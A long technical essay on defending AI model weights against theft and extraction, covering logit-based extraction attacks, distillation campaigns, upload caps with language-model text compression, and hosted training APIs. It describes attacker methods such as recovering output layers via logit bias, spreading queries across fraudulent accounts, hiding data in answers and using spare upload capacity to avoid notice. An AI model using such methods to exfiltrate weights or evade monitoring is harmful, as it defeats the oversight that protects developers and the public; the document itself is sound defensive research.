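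After recovering the last layer, a user can also work out the hidden state for each prompt, up to the same unknown matrix. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to use these hidden states to recover the layer below. Khilar built a toy network to investigate why. In one of its hidden matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. That figure depends heavily on the setup, which confined the inputs to 8 of 64 dimensions. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar limit for realistic models.

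Work on recovering every parameter is still limited to much smaller networks. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) covers attacks on networks built from rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear. Its experiments rely on privileged access at some stages. The paper distinguishes a copy that behaves like the original from one with the same parameters. It treats the number of bits in a response as an upper limit on what an attacker learns, though the attacker may not be able to recover parameters at that rate.

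*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Golowich, Liu and Shetty that an efficient algorithm can learn a language model from its full output probabilities if the logits have a low-rank structure across many different texts. The algorithm learns to reproduce the probabilities and does not need to find the original parameters, so the result gives more reason for concern about the model's behavior being copied than about its weights being recovered.

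### Which limits lower capacity

Some restrictions on an interface reduce the number of possible responses. The owner can calculate how much capacity these remove, and if a separate gateway enforces them, the reduction holds even if the server is compromised. Other restrictions leave each response's capacity unchanged and only force an outside user to send more queries or wait longer. The table covers the restrictions on what the interface returns, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a model of 8 × 10¹² bits.

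| Returned for each token | Capacity in bits | Responses needed to carry the model |
|---|---|---|
| All logits, 16 bits each | 1,600,000 | 5 million |
| All logits, 8 bits each | 800,000 | 10 million |
| All logits, 4 bits each | 400,000 | 20 million |
| Top 20 tokens with 16-bit logprobs | 652 | 12 billion |
| Top 5 tokens with 16-bit logprobs | 163 | 49 billion |
| Sampled token only | 16.6 | 480 billion |

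Removing the logits has the largest effect, lowering capacity by a factor of about 96,000, but a compromised server can still hide data in the text. A top-20 list carries at most 652 bits, since each of its 20 entries consists of a token (16.6 bits) and a number (16 bits). This limit is about 2,500 times lower than the capacity of the full logit vector but 39 times higher than that of the token alone.

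A top-k limit does not by itself stop an outside user from recovering full logit vectors. Carlini and colleagues did so through an interface that returned only five logprobs at a time, by also using logit bias. The limit is therefore much more dependable for bounding a compromised server's output than for protecting the last layer.

Rounding is a weak way to reduce capacity. Going from 16 bits to 8 only halves it, and even at 1 bit per logit a full vector carries 100,000 bits, far more than a top-20 list. Rounding also does little to hide the width, because its errors behave roughly like a small amount of noise and the low-rank pattern remains easy to detect despite noise. In Khilar's toy model, the recovered width was still exact when the noise was as large as the logits' typical size, though the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues rounded LLaMA 7B's weights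 to 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

Deliberate noise reduces capacity only if the gateway adds it and the server cannot predict it. Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then limits each logit to

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the variance of the logits that the gateway permits and N is the variance of the noise. With S/N at 100, the limit is 3.3 bits per logit, or about 330,000 per vector. If the server adds the noise itself, an attacker who controls it can simply leave the noise out, and the capacity does not fall at all. Fresh noise has another weakness, because a user who repeats the same prompt can average it away. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated. More noise made extraction less accurate, but it also made the logits less useful to honest customers.

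Logit bias is part of the request, so limiting it does not change the number of possible responses or reduce how much a compromised server can leak through them. It can, however, make an attack by an outside user much more expensive. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost one-tenth as much when a single query could use both logit bias and logprobs, and OpenAI responded by stopping the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough full outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them.

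Capacity gives a lower bound on this extra work. If an interface returns only one token per query, each answer carries at most log₂ l bits. Learning l independent logits to b bits each therefore takes at least

l × b / log₂ l queries

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per logit, the bound is about 96,000 queries for one logit vector and about 390 million for 4,096 vectors. The best token-only attack that Carlini and colleagues tested used 3.7 queries per logit to get 18 bits of precision, or about 370,000 queries per vector at this vocabulary size. They acknowledged that real logits are not independent, so a better attack might need fewer queries than the bound. Finlayson and colleagues used this dependence. Once a user knows the subspace that the logits lie in, a few thousand logits from a new prompt determine all the others.

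Later work confirms that hiding logits and probabilities does not protect the output layer if users can still set a logit bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted the output layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, from token-only replies, again up to an unknown matrix. With a known range for the logits, they could also find the exact values of two logits in at most 52 queries. Even exact probabilities cannot reveal these values, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But the constant can affect rounding errors when the bias is added, which can change which token wins. Subtracting the largest logit before applying the bias removed every such change in their tests. This hides the constant but still exposes the differences between logits.

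Finlayson and colleagues wrote that removing logit bias would stop the attack, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Customers would lose a tool for blocking unwanted words and controlling what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested a list of forbidden tokens as a partial replacement. They also showed that a provider can disguise a model's width by adding random dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

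Query limits cap the total output per day but not the amount of information each response can carry. A limit that protects the whole model can be far too high to protect the last layer. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 full logit vectors a day. One account would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to receive 8 × 10¹² bits, but it would collect the 4,096 vectors needed for the last layer within five days. An attacker with ten accounts would collect them on the first day. A shared limit for all users would prevent that, but the provider would have to track queries across customers, which Carlini and colleagues considered a serious privacy risk.

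### What providers return in 2026

According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose their top 20 logits, and vLLM, a popular program for running models, can return any number of them. The paper also found that a model's top logits can reveal details of the input that a user would reasonably expect to stay hidden, so logits can leak more than information about the weights.

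OpenAI restricts its reasoning models more tightly. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, notes that available settings vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quoted the error message expected from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI's reasoning models have not accepted a logit bias either.

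In a worst-case budget, the hypothetical service that needed 45 days to transmit the trillion-parameter model as sampled text would need little more than one day if it also returned 20 logprobs for every token. Calls that train a model can also return logprobs, and the owner has to count those too.

### Distillation

Distillation can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable without copying its weights. It trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher and perhaps a different design. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

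Nie and colleagues measured how much of a skill passes through different kinds of output. They made a teacher by training a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics until its score on a standard test rose from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. Each student started from the original model, and the researchers calculated what share of the teacher's 40.6-point gain it recovered.

| What the student learned from | Share of the gain recovered |
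|---|---|
| Top-k logits on the math prompts | 11.8% |
| Full logits on the math prompts | 56.5% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 96.1% |

The written solutions were the most useful, although a sampled token has far less capacity than a logit vector. They included the teacher's step-by-step work, whereas the student in the two logit experiments received only the teacher's predictions for given prompts. Nie and colleagues point out that a user who collects logits while the teacher writes a solution gets the same benefit, so the result does not mean that logits are harmless.

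The students that learned from text used only 2,000 solutions. Even if each had been 500 tokens long, the set would have carried at most 17 million bits. The weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter model fill 9.6 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the students recovered nearly all of the new skill from less than 0.2 percent as many bits as the weights contain. The experiment favored the imitator, because teacher and student shared the same design and starting point and the skill was narrow. The results were less uneven on a programming task, where top-k and full logits each recovered about 45 percent of the gain and text recovered all of it.

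A limit on total bits therefore offers no practical protection. To work, it would have to stop someone from collecting a few thousand good answers, which ordinary customers do every day.

American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers are doing this on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary subscriber could easily reach. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the exchanges would carry at most about 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits in total, or 3.5 percent of the size of the trillion-parameter model. Google described a smaller case, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries to Gemini.

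In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Ten billion tokens would carry at most 2.2 percent of the trillion-parameter model's weights. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and spread their requests across the providers' own interfaces, cloud services, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. These methods make it easy to get around limits on individual accounts.

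The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has substantially shortened their development times. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an earlier White House memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (reported in Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The token counts cannot settle that dispute because they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it contributed to the finished models.

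The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Token counts can help identify these accounts. An account that reaches its maximum usage immediately after opening, or uses far more than its subscription would suggest, deserves a closer look even if it has received a tiny fraction of the model's size in bits. Altering the answers reduces what the imitator gains from each token without changing the number of tokens. If a company wrongly suspects a legitimate customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

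## Caps on total uploads and the effect of compression, 2024 to 2026

Removing logits, rounding response times and fixing the list of error codes all reduce what one response can carry, but a large service sends billions of responses. Its owner can instead limit the total data sent. If the cable out of a data center can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls every machine inside can send out no more than that. The owner need not know which field of which response holds the stolen data, because every field leaves through the same cable. The cap fails to limit only signals that add no bytes, such as deliberate delays.

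*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends this kind of cap to AI companies. It defines five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker. Level 3, aimed at criminal groups and disloyal employees, limits how many requests a customer can make with one set of credentials. Level 4, aimed at most operations by the leading state hacking groups, adds "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" for the systems that store the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate customers, while others expected it to fail against thieves and severely harm customers. The effect of a limit depends largely on how much data a service has to send compared with the size of its model.

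### Greenblatt's proposal

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, tried to estimate that ratio. He asked whether everything a model's servers send out over the model's working life could total less than the size of its weights. If so, an attacker could control the servers for years without getting a complete copy. He later wrote that people had probably invented the idea of a cap independently many times.

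Greenblatt thought this possible because a company that expects its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on should probably spend more on training a better one. He therefore expected a model's lifetime output to be at most 10 to 100 times its training data, and perhaps less than the training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for spending a training budget efficiently, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens it generates would then be within a few orders of magnitude of its parameter count.

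A trillion-parameter model that follows this rule is trained on 20 trillion tokens. If it then generates another 20 trillion, that text can carry 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits at 17.6 bits per token, or 44 times the 8 × 10¹² bits of the weights. If the owner can compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, it takes up only 2 × 10¹² bits, a quarter of the size of the weights. But if the model generates 100 times as many tokens, the compressed text is 25 times the size of the weights. The lifetime guarantee therefore needs both strong compression and moderate use.

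Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because such a model is cheap to run, and then use it heavily. Greenblatt thought gpt-3.5-turbo was probably an example, and he expected an upload cap to protect models like it less well. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that doing the same with a company's best models might reduce the defender's advantage by another factor of ten or so.

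Other features of language models help the defender. Much of the text a model processes is in its prompts, which enter the data center and don't have to leave it. If a service generates several answers and keeps the best, the rejected ones can stay inside, and so can reasoning that users never see. A company's own researchers may account for a large share of the output, for instance by running automated tests and analyzing the results. Greenblatt suggested giving them computers in an adjoining data center with its own upload limit, so that most of their data would never reach the outside world.

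To compress the answers, he proposed dividing the service between an inner and an outer data center:

1. The outer data center receives a prompt, assigns it an ID, and passes both to the inner one. If the answer will involve random sampling, it also sends a seed, which is a number that determines all the random choices.
2. The inner data center, the only place that holds the protected weights, generates the answer.
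3. The inner data center compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model and sends it back with the ID.
4. The outer data center uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text, then delivers it to the user.

The weaker model is outside the upload limit, so it has to be one whose theft the owner could accept. It could be an open model or one of the owner's own models from a generation or two earlier. The owner would train it to imitate the strong model, and could also train the strong model to produce output that the weak one can predict more easily, where this does not make the answers worse.

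At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens take up one bit, while the standard headers on an internet packet take up at least 320 bits. Greenblatt suggested combining ten tokens from each of about 128 answers into one message with roughly 128 bits of text, and designing a new protocol that labels each batch with an 8- or 16-bit ID. An owner who kept the standard headers would have to count them toward the cap or prevent a compromised server from choosing their contents.

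Fairly simple equipment could enforce the cap. Greenblatt proposed splitting the signal in the outgoing fiber so that several independent devices could count the same traffic. Some of these devices would use parts from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual chips contain a backdoor. The cable would also have too little bandwidth to carry the full weights quickly, even if every counter failed.

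### A book for everyone on Earth

Greenblatt illustrated the proposal with GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical model two generations away. He assumed that GPT-4's weights could be compressed to 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters. GPT-6 would then take up 10¹⁴ bytes. For its output, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people:

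100,000 × 8 × 10⁹ = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Uncompressed, at 17.6 bits per token, they would be about 18 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt also made an estimate based on a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Assuming that GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them and that output would grow tenfold with each generation, he estimated 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens over six months of GPT-6.

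The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. For the post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to predict a larger model's answers, then measured how many bits per token were still needed to encode them. The result was below 1 bit, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to be more predictable. The larger model also always chose its most probable token, which made its answers easier to compress than randomly sampled ones. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 10¹⁴ bytes, the same as the weights.

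Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that an upload cap could guarantee, at fairly low cost, that nobody could steal the weights without defeating the data center's physical security. He estimated about a 60 percent chance that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without a strong guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and did not fully know how AI companies used their models.

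Greenblatt later became somewhat more doubtful about the proposal, because companies had started making smaller models. In a comment on the post, he guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would fill only 0.1 terabytes at 8 bits each. Reasoning models like o1-mini also do much of their work while answering, which gives companies another reason to keep them small. But most of that work is reasoning that the service does not have to send to the user, so he thought the change hurt the proposal less than it first appeared to.

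A reader who reviewed *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* answered that models would almost certainly start growing again in 2026. Comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a later post on the same idea, offer some evidence for this. One commenter cited Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5, and a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". The commenter estimated that leading models take up 1 to 10 terabytes, which would still make them 10 to 100 times smaller than Greenblatt's imagined GPT-6. The compressed books would fill 10 terabytes, enough for a thief to copy a 1-terabyte model ten times.

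### Arithmetic coding with a language model

Greenblatt's scheme relies on arithmetic coding, which uses predictions of the next token to encode a text as a short binary number. The sender and the receiver run the same model, so they have the same probabilities for every token. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text.

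Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first has a probability of 1/2 and occupies the interval from 0 to 0.5. The second has a probability of 1/4 and occupies the lowest quarter of that interval, from 0 to 0.125. Every binary fraction that begins 0.000 lies in this smaller interval, so the sender transmits the three bits 000. The receiver identifies the first token because the number is below 0.5, then subdivides that interval in the same way to identify the second.

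A token with probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits, so a token that the model considers 90 percent likely costs only 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10. If the strong model writes tokens with probabilities P and the weak model predicts them with probabilities Q, the average cost per token is

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) measures the randomness in the strong model's choices. KL(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because of the weak model's prediction errors. Greenblatt thought the total might be reduced to the KL term alone. The shared seed could make this possible because the outer data center already has the random numbers used for the strong model's choices, but he was not certain which coding scheme would achieve it.

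Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well arithmetic coding compresses real chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the shared predictor. They sorted a public collection of conversations into 50 topics, trained a separate adapter for each of ten topics, and compressed conversations that the adapters had not been trained on. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, counting each original token as log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits.

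| Predictor | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B with an adapter for the wrong topic (average) | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B with an adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B with the adapter for the right topic | 0.09 |

A real service would have to choose the adapter automatically. The researchers' method picked the right topic from the prompt only 55 percent of the time but still gave almost the full benefit, because even a wrong adapter had learned the general form of chatbot answers. With the right adapter, role-play and fiction compressed to a ratio of 0.05, while general chat and creative writing reached only 0.11. On a second collection of conversations, the right adapter lowered the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

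Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token, so a ratio of 0.09 is about 1.35 bits per token, more than 13 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Rinberg and colleagues compressed finished text without a shared seed and so had to use bits to encode its randomness. They also did not train the model that wrote the text to be predictable.

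Arithmetic coding requires the sender and receiver to have exactly the same probabilities, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or when it processes a different mix of requests at once. One mismatch can make the rest of an answer undecodable. Rinberg and colleagues proposed restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error ruins only one block, but they still consider reliable decoding across different machines an open problem. Any bits a service adds to keep the two sides synchronized also count toward the cap.

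### Shorter answers and yes-or-no questions

Users rarely need one exact sequence of words, so a service can also save bits by rewriting its response. Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the compression ratio was 0.073 for the original solutions and 0.039 for the rewritten ones. Writing ten versions and sending the most compressible one lowered the ratio to 0.034.

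The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size fell only by about half, because the phrases that Claude removed, such as "Therefore", were highly predictable and had added little to the compressed size. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for learning, and a student may want the steps that the rewriting removes.

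The paper's most extreme method is based on the game twenty questions. A small model outside the protected data center attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether its approach to a certain step is correct. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its solution. The questions don't have to be sent, because the protected data center can generate the same ones by running an identical copy of the small model on the same prompt. Only the ten answers leave, at 1 bit each. Claude Opus's ordinary solution to an AIME problem averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so the compression ratio is about 0.0006.

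The researchers used Claude Haiku as the small model and looked at problems that Haiku got wrong on its own and Opus got right. After ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of them on standard tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. To measure Opus's contribution, they also had Haiku answer its own questions and, in another version, had Opus both write and answer the questions. The table gives the percentage of problems that Haiku then solved.

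| Test | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

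Haiku did almost as well without Opus, so most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The 72 percent figure also comes from only 12 problems. Opus's answers added 1.5 percentage points on the programming test, and on AIME Haiku did better alone. Gains on the programming and expert tests were larger only when Opus also wrote the questions, which the real protocol does not allow. The researchers also made the test easier by giving Opus the correct solution to consult while it answered.

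An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent the answer itself in 10 bits. The ten yes-or-no replies used the same capacity much less efficiently. They work poorly when the small model asks the wrong questions. In some failures, Haiku confirmed every step of a solution that was wrong from the start. In others, mostly in programming, it asked about minor improvements and never about the bug. Increasing the questions from 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

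The researchers say in their companion post that the protocol is not ready for production because it succeeds on only some responses. A service that used it would need to detect every failure, since a user who received a wrong answer might never know that the large model had solved the problem. The large model could detect many failures by simulating the whole exchange first, and could send its full answer as compressed text whenever the small model still got the problem wrong. But those full answers would make up most of the data sent. If the protocol handled 30 percent of the traffic and the rest was compressed to a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would still be 0.063. Nobody has shown that the method works for essays, advice or other tasks without a single correct answer.

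Rinberg and colleagues also imagine several layers of models, with stricter upload limits on the more capable ones. The most capable model would send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which would write the full responses. This makes sense only if theft of the weaker model would be much less dangerous.

### Weights also compress

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, but an exact copy does not shrink much. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) reports that a common 16-bit storage format uses 8 bits of each weight for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, but that these 8 bits contain only about 2.6 bits of information. The other 8 bits are almost incompressible, so perfect compression would still need about 10.6 bits per weight, a saving of about a third. The tool in Cloudflare's *Unweight* announcement made a language model 22 percent smaller. By comparison, compression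 with the right adapter shrinks chatbot text by more than 90 percent.

The thief can shrink the upload much further by accepting an imperfect copy and retraining it afterward. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score may understate the damage, because the copy also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

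The same paper reports a less favorable result for a larger model. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on the exam, although it received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model. At about 3 bits, it scored 65.5 percent. Brown and colleagues suggest that much larger models could shrink up to 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test how well a model that size performs after such compression. Sixteen-fold compression is a reasonable assumption for a cautious defender, but nobody has demonstrated it on a model valuable enough to steal.

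### One terabyte of weights, one terabyte of text

The companion post estimates how much text compression would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model from a company that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day. Without compression, the cap has to allow 1 terabyte a day, so an attacker who takes over all of that capacity can steal the model in one day. If the text compresses to 0.09 of its original size, the cap can fall to 90 gigabytes a day and the theft takes about 11 days, which the post rounds to 10.

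The post calculates its times for weights sent at full size. Compressing them 16-fold first, to 62.5 gigabytes, would cut the 11 days to 17 hours. But Brown and colleagues measured their compression relative to 16 bits per parameter, and a 1-terabyte model with a trillion parameters already uses only 8. Reducing it to 1.15 bits makes it about 7 times smaller, so the theft takes 1.6 days.

| Outgoing text | Daily cap | Original weights | Weights 7 times smaller | Weights 16 times smaller |
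|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Mistral-7B alone (0.18) | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 19 hours | 8 hours |
| With the right adapter (0.09) | 90 GB | 11 days | 1.6 days | 17 hours |
| Brief rewrites (0.039) | 39 GB | 26 days | 3.7 days | 1.6 days |

The last row applies an AIME result to all of a company's traffic, which is probably too optimistic. In the post's calculations, rewriting provides only 20 days, and the question-and-answer protocol would provide 250 days if it worked every time. Any of these methods would give a private adapter of 100 megabytes far less protection.

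Compressing the text helps only because it lets the owner lower the cap. The attacker can still fill every permitted bit with weights, and a compressed stream leaves no unused space for the owner to reclaim. The owner also has to set the cap above average traffic to allow for busy periods. The post suggests allowing short bursts but enforcing a firm daily total.

### How much text leaves a data center

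The post's estimate of 1 terabyte a day is rough and contains an error. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post converts these to 500 gigabytes at 2 bytes per token, but the correct figure is 2 terabytes. It then assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the conversion corrected, the same assumptions give 4 terabytes a day. Every time in the table would then be a quarter as long, and the 11 days would become less than 3.

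A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* made a separate estimate based on Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Google sent out about 7 terabytes of text a day, or 700 gigabytes per data center if it used ten. Google's total had doubled in the previous two months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would have grown 16-fold by the time of the comment eight months later, to about 11 terabytes per data center per day. The commenter's final estimate was 1 to 10 terabytes per data center per day, and the post's author largely agreed. Neither the share of output nor the number of data centers is public, so the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

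If the size of the weights also varies from 1 to 10 terabytes, a cap based on uncompressed text could delay a thief by between 2.4 hours and 10 days. Compressing the text to 9% of its original size raises the range to between 27 hours and 111 days. If the thief also shrinks the weights 16-fold, the range falls to between 1.7 hours and 7 days. A company can replace these guesses with measurements of its own traffic, which is one reason Greenblatt thought AI companies should investigate the idea themselves.

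A per-data-center estimate also assumes that the attacker has compromised only one data center. Upload capacities add up, so an attacker inside ten data centers that hold the same model could finish in a tenth of the time.

### Taking all the traffic

These times assume that the attacker uses all the capacity the cap allows. Another commenter objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and argued that the real limit depends on how much spare capacity the cap leaves for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can continue. The post's author agreed that an attacker was unlikely to take all the traffic and said anyone could scale the result. If the attacker can use a tenth of the capacity, the theft takes ten times as long, so the 17 hours become 7 days and the 11 days become 111.

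He still preferred to start from the full capacity because it does not require guessing what an attacker can get away with. It is also easy to check, since the program that enforces a cap should need fewer than 200 lines of code. Anthropic already uses upload limits as part of its defenses. The hours matter because someone at the company must work out why a service failed and shut off the connection before the theft is complete. In the uncompressed case with 16-fold smaller weights, the company would have an hour and a half.

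An attacker can attract less notice by using only the spare capacity under the cap. Suppose ordinary traffic averages 90 gigabytes a day and the owner sets the cap at 180 to allow for peaks. The attacker could then send another 90 gigabytes a day without causing any requests to fail. The owner therefore also needs an alarm for days when uploads exceed what customers requested.

The attacker could also hide a little data in every genuine answer. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined a leak of 128 bytes per session from a service with a 0.64-terabyte model. The theft would take 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, or five months at a billion sessions a month. Greenblatt expected such leaks to be hard to sustain at a high rate, because users would notice strange or poor answers. If text compresses to 1.35 bits per token, an ordinary 1,000-token answer takes up about 1,350 bits, so an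 attacker who hides 128 bytes (1,024 bits) in it has to control most of the choices that make its wording unpredictable. Filters for improbable text and the verification method that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 are meant to reduce how much an attacker can hide.

Greenblatt acknowledged that an upload cap leaves other attacks open. Intruders could use the model inside the data center without copying it, which he considered less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious problem. They could also try to distill it there into a smaller model that would be easier to send out, though this would occupy many processors for a long time and might be no easier than training a model elsewhere. Someone with physical access could also carry the weights out on a storage device.

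## Saved adapters and hosted training interfaces, 2024 to 2026

Upload caps work best for a service that returns only text, because text is small and compresses well. Some services also let customers train a model, and these return files of trained weights, such as adapters. A 100-megabyte adapter can carry as many bits as 45 million tokens of text, and a customer may want several a day.

The AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a training service, in 2025. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* contrasts it with earlier services such as OpenAI's, which ran the provider's own training algorithm on a customer's examples. Tinker offers simpler commands from which customers can build their own algorithms. The customer's program runs on their own computer and sends examples to Tinker's servers, which hold the base model and a new adapter. For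 each batch of examples, one command has the servers calculate a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions were, and a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each number in the adapter. Another command makes the adjustment.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, sees this design as a way to protect weights from a company's own staff. Its informed guess is that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI companies run scripts on machines that can read the weights, so they could copy the weights elsewhere. An internal service like Tinker would let most of them work without that access. They could still try to hack its servers, but Redwood considers servers far easier to defend.

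Tinker mostly does not involve protected weights. Every model in an earlier list, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, came from a family with public weights, such as Qwen, Llama or gpt-oss. Thinking Machines briefly made an exception in November 2026, when it offered customers a 594-billion-parameter model for training while the model's weights were still closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could train adapters and sample from them, but could not download them until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted training as a stage between ordinary access and full release, during which the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

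### What a training service returns

A Tinker training call returns the loss and, in Thinking Machines' example code, the logprobs of the tokens in the customer's examples. Customers can also request the logprob of every token in a prompt, and each logprob is a 32-bit number according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.SampleResponse*. The table assumes 32 bits for each loss and logprob, and 17.6 bits for each token.

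| What the customer receives | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| Loss for one batch | 32 |
| Logprobs of training examples | 32 per token |
| Logprobs of a prompt | 32 per token |
| Top 20 tokens and logprobs at each position in a prompt | 992 per token |
| Sampled text with logprobs | 49.6 per token |
| A 100-megabyte adapter | 8 × 10⁸ per file |

A chat service can mostly ignore prompt length when measuring its output bandwidth, but a training service can return a 32-bit logprob for every token a customer submits, which is more data than a sampled token carries. Training on 100 million tokens would return 3.2 × 10⁹ bits of logprobs, or 400 megabytes, four times the size of the 100-megabyte adapter.

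An owner could return only the loss, which would take 32,000 bits for a run of a thousand steps. But some reinforcement-learning methods need the individual logprobs, and so do loss functions that customers write and run on their own computers. The owner could run those functions on the server instead, but that would put customers' code close to the weights.

Thinking Machines' software reference page *TrainingClient* also lists gradients among the results of a training call. Redwood Research describes the gradients as accumulating on the server, where they need not use any of the output budget. Anyone copying the design should check whether gradients leave the server, because a gradient has one number for each number in the adapter, and returning it after every step would use roughly as much output as exporting a new adapter each time.

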